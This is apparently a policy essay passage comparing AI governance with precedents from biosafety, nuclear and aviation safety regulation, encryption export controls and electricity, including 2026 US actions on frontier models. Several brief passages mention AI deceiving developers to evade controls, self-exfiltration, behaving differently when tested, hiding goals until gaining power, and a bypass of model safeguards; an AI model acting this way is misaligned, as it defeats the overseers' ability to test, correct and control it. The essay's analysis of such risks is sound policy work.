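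These rules remain much looser than those for laboratories. NIH requires laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4 to report even a potential exposure immediately. Most of the incidents SB 53 covers involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Companies also write their own plans, so AI has no standard that means roughly the same thing everywhere, as biosafety level 3 does. Manheim observed that no international law bans the development of dangerous AI, and this is still true.

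Biology took decades to get this far. NIH introduced guidelines for genetic engineering in the 1970s and did not propose extending them to all biohazards until August 2026 (NIH, 2026). Biologists also had a reason to comply, since, as Manheim mentions in passing, the rules protect the people who follow them. A careless laboratory worker may be the first to fall ill, but an engineer who skips a safety test on an AI model runs no special risk. AI rules will therefore probably need more outside checking than biosafety rules to get the same compliance.

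## The safety-industry precedent: licences, safety cases and accident investigation

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman explained how he thought Congress should regulate AI. Near the end, Senator Peter Welch remarked, "You don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license", and said the same of AI systems (US Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy." *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) notes that Welch was referring back to an earlier remark by Senator Lindsey Graham.

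Reactor licences, like the rules for aircraft and medicines, guard against accidents, which treaties and deterrence do not. This is the main attraction of the safety industries as a precedent, because misaligned AI could cause harm that nobody intended. These industries also have a good safety record. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett estimates that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one per 350,000 boardings around 1970 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Some of that fall came from better engines and navigation rather than regulation.

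The witnesses did not agree on what to license. Altman wanted an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with independent audits and tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus preferred a review before a product reached 100 million people, like the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses. Welch's own comparison, to nuclear reactors, was the strictest. A reactor needs a licence before anyone builds it, while a company needs the FDA's approval only to sell a drug it has already developed, which for AI would be too late to prevent any danger that arose during training.

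The safety industries rely on four main mechanisms, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Mechanism | Typical use | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Medicines | A product that stays the same, a fixed point of sale, and harms that trials can reveal |
| Safety case | British nuclear plants | Engineers who know why the design is safe |
| Accident investigation | Airliners | Many similar machines, and a way to repair or ground them all |
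| Operator liability and insurance | Nuclear plants | A known operator, a traceable cause, and losses that someone can pay for |

### Approval before sale

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. For a new medicine it works roughly like this:

1. The company tests the molecule on animals and registers it with the regulator.
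2. A small trial, usually in healthy volunteers, looks for toxic effects.
3. Larger trials in patients examine whether the drug is safe and whether it works.
4. The company submits the results in an enormous dossier, and the regulator approves or refuses the drug.
5. After approval the regulator collects reports of side effects, and it can demand more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

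A drug regulator's veto over new products makes companies test more than they otherwise would. It also makes them behave well between applications, because the newest drugs earn the most and every new drug needs approval. AI companies also depend on their latest products, so they would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with a regulator.

The harder part is defining what the regulator has approved. A drug molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it. To show the senators how AI differs, Marcus pointed out that a few weeks after OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, someone else built Auto-GPT, free software that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code. A regulator that had just approved the underlying model would have had to decide whether this was a new product. FDA officials have run into this problem with medical AI. According to RAPS, a professional society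 for regulatory specialists, they think many AI models need repeated evaluation in the hospitals that use them, and that the effort "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme".

Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so there are standard ways to measure liver damage, and side effects usually occur often enough in trials for statistics to be useful. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that either is true of frontier AI. The AI Now Institute (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach suits applications better than the general models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance every harm a general model might cause. Regulating applications is sensible for a program that reads X-rays, but it helps less with frontier AI, where the worry is about abilities that every application built on the model would share.

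Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval regulation, and suggest that governments experiment while testing methods improve. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to it but also lists much work that would have to be done first.

### Safety cases

Some systems are too complicated, or too few, for anything like a drug trial. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer bears the burden of proof, so an unconvinced regulator can refuse permission without showing that the system is dangerous. One proposal in Hatz's review, "affirmative safety", would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance.

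To make a safety case for a reactor, engineers first list hazards, such as a loss of cooling, and decide how rare each must be. They then argue that the design meets those targets, perhaps because it has two pumps with separate power supplies, and support each step with test results and maintenance records. Independent reviewers look for flaws in the argument. The engineers revise the argument whenever the plant changes, until it closes.

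Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched safety cases for AI. One is an argument that a model lacks the skill to help with serious cyberattacks, and another is an argument that safeguards would contain a model even if it tried to do harm. AI companies have adopted safety cases more readily than licences or accident investigation. Feakins and colleagues report that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. In its latest policy, Anthropic asks for arguments much like safety cases instead of fixed lists of controls.

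Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI safety cases leave out most of what makes the method work. Developers tend to write them after training and to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not simply because test planes have stayed in the air. They would want an AI developer to consider, for instance, before adopting a new training method, whether it might make a model's reasoning harder to read. If AI companies use the name without the techniques, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

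Safety cases should start earlier in development, but this may not achieve as much for AI as it does for engines. An engineer can explain why a second pump reduces the risk of overheating, but AI developers often cannot explain why a change in training makes a model less likely to deceive them. A safety case that covered the whole of development would therefore still contain a lot of guesswork.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its writers already believed. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over thirty years, and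 had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

### What failure-free tests can show

The simplest evidence to put in a safety case is a long run of tests without a failure. Suppose a system fails at random in a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

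(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or approximately *n* ≥ 3/*p*

It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and about 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million. If one of those 3 million trials fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. If the developer retrains the system to remove the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

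Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flying hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years without one to demonstrate this, so manufacturers rely on design instead. If two independent systems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A second copy of an AI model is therefore a poor check on the first, because both are likely to make the same mistakes.

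AI does have one advantage here, in that a company can run millions of tests in parallel. But the calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of what users ask for is of a kind the tests never included. If the failure rate is *a* in the tested conditions and *b* in the others, the overall rate is:

0.99*a* + 0.01*b*

Three million clean trials show that *a* is probably below one in a million, but they provide no information about *b*, which could be as high as 1. The overall rate could then be about one in 100, or 10,000 times the rate the company thought it had established, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce that figure. Drug trials often exclude pregnant women and the very old, but the problem is milder there because their bodies are at least similar to those of the people in the trial. An AI system could behave differently in use than in tests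 because users think of something new, or because the system recognises that it is being tested.

### Accident investigation and near misses

Airlines learned much of what they know about safety from crashes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates each crash. Its staff examine the wreckage and flight recorders, reconstruct what happened, and publish a probable cause with recommendations. The board is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as an airline. Litigants cannot use the board's own findings as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to resist an investigation.

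Investigators can learn the same lessons from near misses, before anyone dies. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the FAA and the space agency NASA set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them, and NASA removes the names and circulates the warnings. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

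One of the studies in Hatz's review recommends something similar for AI, in which developers decide beforehand which events they will have to report. That seems wise, since a company that has just had an embarrassing failure will be tempted to classify it as something else. California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents, but the state that receives the reports can also fine them, so they have little incentive to report a near miss voluntarily.

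Accident investigation is in some ways the easiest of the four mechanisms to transfer to AI. It does not require anyone to list the possible harms in advance, and a log of everything an AI system did could serve as its flight recorder. But the lessons may not last as long as they do in aviation. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades, so an inspector who finds a cracked part in one knows what to look for in the rest. AI companies replace their models within months, and a fault in one model may be absent from the next or take a form nobody recognises.

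### Liability and compulsory insurance

In most countries with nuclear power, the law directs all claims from a nuclear accident to the plant's operator, even if a supplier was at fault. This avoids a long argument about who caused the accident. The operator must also carry insurance. In return, the law usually caps the operator's liability. Hatz describes a study that proposes this arrangement for AI catastrophes.

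The American version dates from 1957. The operator of a large nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every commercial reactor in the country contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damage.

When companies share the cost of accidents, each has a stake in the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American operators founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and the grades affect what they pay for insurance. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends that AI companies regulate themselves similarly because they are "hostages of one another". The comparison of incentives is good, but the electricity companies of 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so they could share what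 they knew without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be showing each other their most valuable secrets. The electricity companies also had a government regulator behind them that could shut a plant down.

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies instead of creating an agency. Lawsuits would work for harms that a company can afford to pay for, and compulsory insurance would extend that to somewhat larger ones. Neither does much to deter the worst outcomes, because a bankrupt company pays nothing more however great the damage. A liability cap like the nuclear industry's would limit a company's losses even before bankruptcy.

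### American approval in 2026

The United States now has something close to pre-sale approval for frontier AI, although no law provides for it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites companies to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before the companies give them to other trusted partners. Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not establish a licensing system and that companies can decline to take part.

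Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to compulsory licensing.

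If so, the system lacks half of what Carpenter and Ezell describe. The government has shown that it can stop a release, but AI companies would not know what evidence it expects, as companies preparing for an FDA review do. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework or said which models it covers.

Senators were drafting a more conventional version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not yet decided who would run the tests.

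State laws borrow different parts of the precedent. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That list includes neither an independent investigator nor compulsory insurance. *Regulating the Frontier* defends transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The European Union's AI Act is closer to product approval, since it requires high-risk systems to be assessed against set standards before they go into use.

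### Capture, delay and political control

Hawley preferred lawsuits because he thought companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. Marcus, who supported an agency, worried that it would impose burdens only large companies could bear. Even the FAA relied on a company it regulated, letting Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would probably depend on companies at least as heavily. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that companies would run "circles around" an agency that lacked its own scientific expertise.

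In response, Altman proposed applying the strictest rules only to the few leading developers. This would protect small competitors, though the leading developers would also know most about where to set the threshold. His later conduct does not fit the theory that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep rivals out, because a company with that aim would have had reason to keep asking for it. Instead, in May 2025 he told senators that badly designed regulation must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025), and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted a marked shift in his position. The change was partly one of emphasis, however, since Altman had already named slowing American industry as a danger in 2023.

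Critics also say that approval takes too long. Developing a medicine often takes ten years or more, but Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the regulator's decision. OpenAI chose to spend more than six months examining GPT-4 before releasing it, and the government's hold on GPT-5.6 lasted about 12 days. Reviews of that length would not cripple the industry, but they might not reveal much, since even the long biological trial Anthropic supported produced ambiguous results.

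The events of 2026 did most to strengthen the objection that governments will abuse the power to block AI models. The Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI approval agency to punish companies that are out of political favour, and considers this especially dangerous because AI can produce speech. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, fears that an administration could give its own party early access to a new model. Cato regards FDA-style approval as deeply flawed, whereas the Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. The Center's position is stronger, because the administration blocked Anthropic's models without any approval law, and refusing to pass one would leave that power in place without those safeguards. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under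 a statute with a clear and fair process.

### Whether AI can be recalled

Approval is less risky if the regulator can correct its mistakes. Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* (March 2026) argues that governance modelled on pharmaceuticals does not work for AI. Three months later, Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. and announced that day that it was removing both models from a service with hundreds of millions of users. It restored access to Fable 5 a little over two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). No drug company could act that quickly. About 20 million Americans had taken the painkiller Vioxx by the time its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The withdrawal could not help people the drug had already harmed.

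The slogan holds mainly for models that anyone can download, and the federal framework leaves those out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a policy specialist who says the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove the software it has already written for other companies.

A regulator also needs a standard for deciding when to order a recall. The FAA can ground every aircraft of one type if it finds a dangerous defect in one that the others probably share, and it publishes what the owners must fix. The letter to Anthropic gave no details. The company understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration the company saw, the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic objected that recalling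 models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass.

When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, airlines put other aircraft on many of its routes. A hospital or power company that had built its work around one AI model might have no replacement at a day's notice, and a regulator who knew that would be slower to order a recall.

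## The ordinary-technology precedent: electricity, the internet and encryption

If the history of electricity is a guide, it will be a long time before many hospitals or power companies depend on AI so heavily that they could not manage without it. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years. The economic historian Paul David traced the delay to how factories were organized. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor, laid out the building to suit the flow of work, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

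*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case for grouping AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. In it, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on David's work. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic legislation or a scientific breakthrough, and that its effects will come slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they call electricity and the internet normal too. So many readers misunderstood the word that, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

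### Why diffusion takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into an application people can use. Diffusion is the spread of the application through society, including the changes in firms, habits and laws that make it useful. Rapid invention does not guarantee rapid innovation or diffusion.

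AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, because better cars can drive on more roads and collect more data. But this process has taken more than two decades, since mistakes on a real road can kill people. Hospitals have also learned to be cautious. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

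Many people can adopt a technology but use it little, even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

A little arithmetic helps to explain why a large improvement in AI might have a small effect on output. Suppose AI does a share *s* of a job *k* times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

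1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If coding takes a third of the time in a software project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only 1.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) makes a similar argument, describing knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" in which AI compresses only the execution step.

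The argument would fail if AI could take over much more of the job. At 95%, the formula's limit would rise from 1.5 to 20. The forecast of slow change therefore depends on people keeping a substantial share of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, partly because organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, and partly because a trial of a drug or an economic policy takes time however clever its designer is.

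The ordinary-technology precedent draws on several cases, unlike the nuclear one. Steam, electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to change the economy. That record is useful only if AI belongs in the same class. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but says it does not follow that AI is like past technologies. Belonging to this class also does not make a technology safe. RAND (2025) lists AI with the steam engine and electricity and still warns that AI could "disempower many humans".

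Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to forecast the pace of change, but they say no useful reference class exists for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. These positions are compatible because many technologies have spread through economies, while none has escaped human control. The history of electricity therefore provides evidence about the pace of change but little evidence about the worst risks.

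### Spreading a technology or inventing it first

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies the diffusion argument to competition between countries. He argues that using a general-purpose technology widely does more to make a country a great power than dominating the newest industries, which is the usual explanation for a country's rise.

Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding argues that this happened because American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to take the lead. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because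 computers spread more widely through its economy.

If Ding is right, a Manhattan Project for AI would be the wrong way to compete with China. A government would do better to train people who can use AI in ordinary firms, and to accept that rivals will soon copy any breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Ding's work to make a similar case, and recommend that governments pay for open public data, AI training and a more reliable electricity grid.

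Ding's cases concern economic strength over decades, but a lead in invention can matter sooner in war. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in 1914, German chemists' new method of making ammonia kept the country's armies supplied with explosives. People who fear that one company's superintelligence could give a country a decisive advantage are worried about a similar lead, which could be dangerous without spreading through an economy.

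### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than on non-proliferation, which limits who has powerful AI. They think non-proliferation would need increasingly harsh enforcement, because the methods are widely known and the cost of training a model of given ability keeps falling. They also think it would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws, just as widespread dependence on Windows let computer worms spread so far in the 2000s.

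"AI as Normal Technology" uses phishing emails to argue for putting defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against both human and AI-written fraud. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from a chatbot.

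They acknowledge a conflict between the two approaches. Releasing model weights openly would spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, but could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They cautiously favour open release and say governments should be ready to change course.

They also rely mainly on downstream defences against misaligned AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that it may be zero and that research might show this. They argue that organisations would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail early. This argument is persuasive for systems that fail as openly as the boat-racing program did. They rely on developers to detect deception by a system that hides its goals until it has power, which they consider an engineering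 problem.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI's economic effects so far are normal but its risks are not. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow diffusion does not delay misuse. A criminal can use a new model without first retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator. Their case against restrictions depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

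Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they are now mainly used for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The transition to the internet was rougher. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Even if defenders eventually win, they may need time to prepare, and restrictions on new models can give them some.

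### Four technologies compared

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, offers a way to choose between precedents instead of arguing for one. It compares four technologies by what resources they needed, whether governments had physical things to control, and whether people agreed on the danger.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
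|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk apparent early | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resources needed to compete | Very large | Smaller over time | Small | Small |
| Physical things to control | Uranium, plutonium, missiles | Network hardware | Almost none | Cell cultures, human trials |
| Agreement on the risk | Broad | Little to agree on at first | Partial, then lost | Broad in the 1970s, weaker later |
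| Main approach | Treaties and inspection | Open technical standards | Export controls | Research pause, then guidelines |

Vermeer suggests nuclear-style governance if AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. If the risks are minimal, the internet is a better model. If AI is dangerous but cheap, genetic engineering may be the most useful precedent, and governments should be wary of repeating what they did with encryption.

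In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried that altered microbes might cause cancer. They asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and everyone did. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Vermeer attributes this success partly to a small community with shared values and a narrow question about safety. Scientists later tried to prevent the editing of human embryos for pregnancy, but such editing raised ethical questions that they could not settle among themselves. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it.

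There was also no agreement on the danger when the March 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI training. Vermeer notes that developers, including many who had signed the letter, promptly ignored it.

The comparison is useful, but the precedent that best fits AI can change. The nuclear precedent fits fairly well while a frontier model is in training, because training depends on specialized chips, but encryption fits better once a company publishes the weights. The internet precedent is the hardest to apply in advance. The internet's designers had no obvious danger to plan for, and many of its security problems became clear only when the network was expensive to change. Choosing this precedent for AI requires confidence that the risks are small, which the two sides dispute.

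### The encryption export controls

Hardly anyone outside government used strong encryption before the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. According to *Restricting dangerous research*, the RSA algorithm of 1978 made their idea much more useful and ended the US government's near-monopoly on the best civilian cryptography.

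The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. When that failed, it warned the engineers' professional body that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules. Congress responded with hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking openly with universities, and Vermeer credits this with a period of agreement in which academics accepted that some security review of their research was legitimate and the NSA accepted limits on that review.

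The agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption as much as spies did. The government still treated strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits allow about a trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Finding a 128-bit key at that speed would take far longer than the age of the universe.

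The controls worked badly against people determined to get round them. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

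In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Pressure from Congress and court cases over free speech weakened the export controls, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of them. By then American software firms had lost sales to foreign competitors. The rules had also slowed the use of strong encryption at home and left weak "export-grade" options in common standards. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make some browsers and websites use those options.

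Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although the people the NSA worried about most could still obtain it. A delay of two decades may have been very useful to an intelligence agency that wanted to read ordinary foreign traffic. But slowing down everyone except the most determined would be a poor result for a government that wants to keep a dangerous AI model from terrorists.

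The encryption precedent is strongest as an argument against trying to suppress model weights that a company has already published. It is less relevant to controlling the training of new models, because one programmer could write PGP on a home computer and nobody can train a frontier model that way. Encryption also protects nearly everyone who uses it, so its spread made the internet safer. It is uncertain whether the spread of powerful AI would do the same, and the effect may differ between hacking and biological weapons.

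### Regulating what people do with AI

General-purpose technologies have rarely had a regulator of their own. When boilers kept exploding on American steamboats in the nineteenth century, Congress required inspections of the boats rather than licences to make steam engines. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor would leave medical AI to medical regulators and self-driving cars to transport regulators. They point out that the self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

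Liability fits this approach when a court can trace the harm, as it usually can in a car crash, where the vehicle and the injured person are identifiable. They give social media as a counterexample, because researchers still dispute how much harm its algorithms do, and neither lawsuits nor regulators have changed the companies much. They think some uses of AI will resemble cars and others social media, so they want companies to disclose more and report failures before the harms are clear. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument gives no reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

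The internet is the model for open standards and public investment. The US government paid for much of the early research and was an important first customer, but it let engineers set the technical rules through documents that anyone could comment on. In 1995 it handed the main network over to private companies. The government lost some control as a result. For example, the engineers' standards body once refused an American request to make lawful surveillance easier.

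Resilience requires more of governments than this history may suggest. The state would have to pay for security testing in schools and hospitals, track dangerous biological materials and coordinate many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at such work and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking. Someone less optimistic that it will improve could reasonably prefer a restriction on a few companies, which an administration can impose quickly.

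### Fast progress and slow adoption in 2026

By May 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to the company. In an assessment that Anthropic commissioned, the evaluation organisation METR found that the company's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as they previously would have in two (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

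In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI to far surpass people, as it had in chess, in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. Mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can check the result without waiting for patients, customers or courts, but it is still a big addition to what they expected to be a short list.

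The effects on work look much more ordinary. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the code at many software teams. These teams were releasing software moderately faster, but it was unclear whether users were any better off, and companies still needed engineers. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms announcing mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor found that by late May 2026 one company had said yes, accounting for 46 of the about 25,000 workers covered by the announcements. The layoff count is weaker evidence than it looks, because they also say that AI affects employment mostly by slowing hiring, which layoff notices don't record.

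Both sets of findings can be correct, because METR measured invention and the figures on software releases and layoffs reflect diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a large gap between the two, but some of their opponents also expect a gap for now. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, forecasts superintelligence by 2030 and agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says the opposing view is that the great transformation will come very shortly after superintelligence arrives. Modest gains before then are therefore weak evidence for either side.

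In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes tests that might do better. One is whether labour markets, schools and courts can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. So far they appear to be coping. Another is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight. METR's finding is a step in that direction, but at Anthropic people still direct the research.

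Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but by September 2025 they thought they had been wrong. People came to the internet gradually as computers became cheaper, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and forces them to decide whether to use it. They still argued that access is different from use, noting that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

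They also wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, which makes it difficult to test. They did say in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Even then, they thought obstacles in the outside world would prevent superintelligence.

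A year later Narayanan went further and argued that a fully closed loop of this kind could upset the balance between human and AI control. He called regulating it more important and more practical than limiting computing power. This is a significant shift from the original argument that governments should worry mainly about deployment, because such a loop could run inside a laboratory before there was any product to regulate. Neither electricity nor the internet is much of a model for such a rule. The DNA pause of the 1970s is closer. OpenAI has already said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, although AI companies have much more money at stake than the biologists who stopped their experiments.

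## Whether the choice of precedent changes decisions or only justifies them

An official who compares AI with the DNA experiments of the 1970s is more likely to recommend a pause than one who compares it with electricity. Khong could not fully settle from the documents he used for 1965 whether historical comparisons shape advice or only justify it. Experimenters can test this more directly by choosing at random which comparison each person sees. If the groups then give different advice by more than chance would explain, the comparison affected the advice.

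### Advice on invented and real crises

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science undergraduates what the United States should do about an aggressive state threatening a small democracy. The students read different versions of the story, which varied in details irrelevant to the answer. In one, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall. Students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended a more forceful response than those whose version recalled Vietnam.

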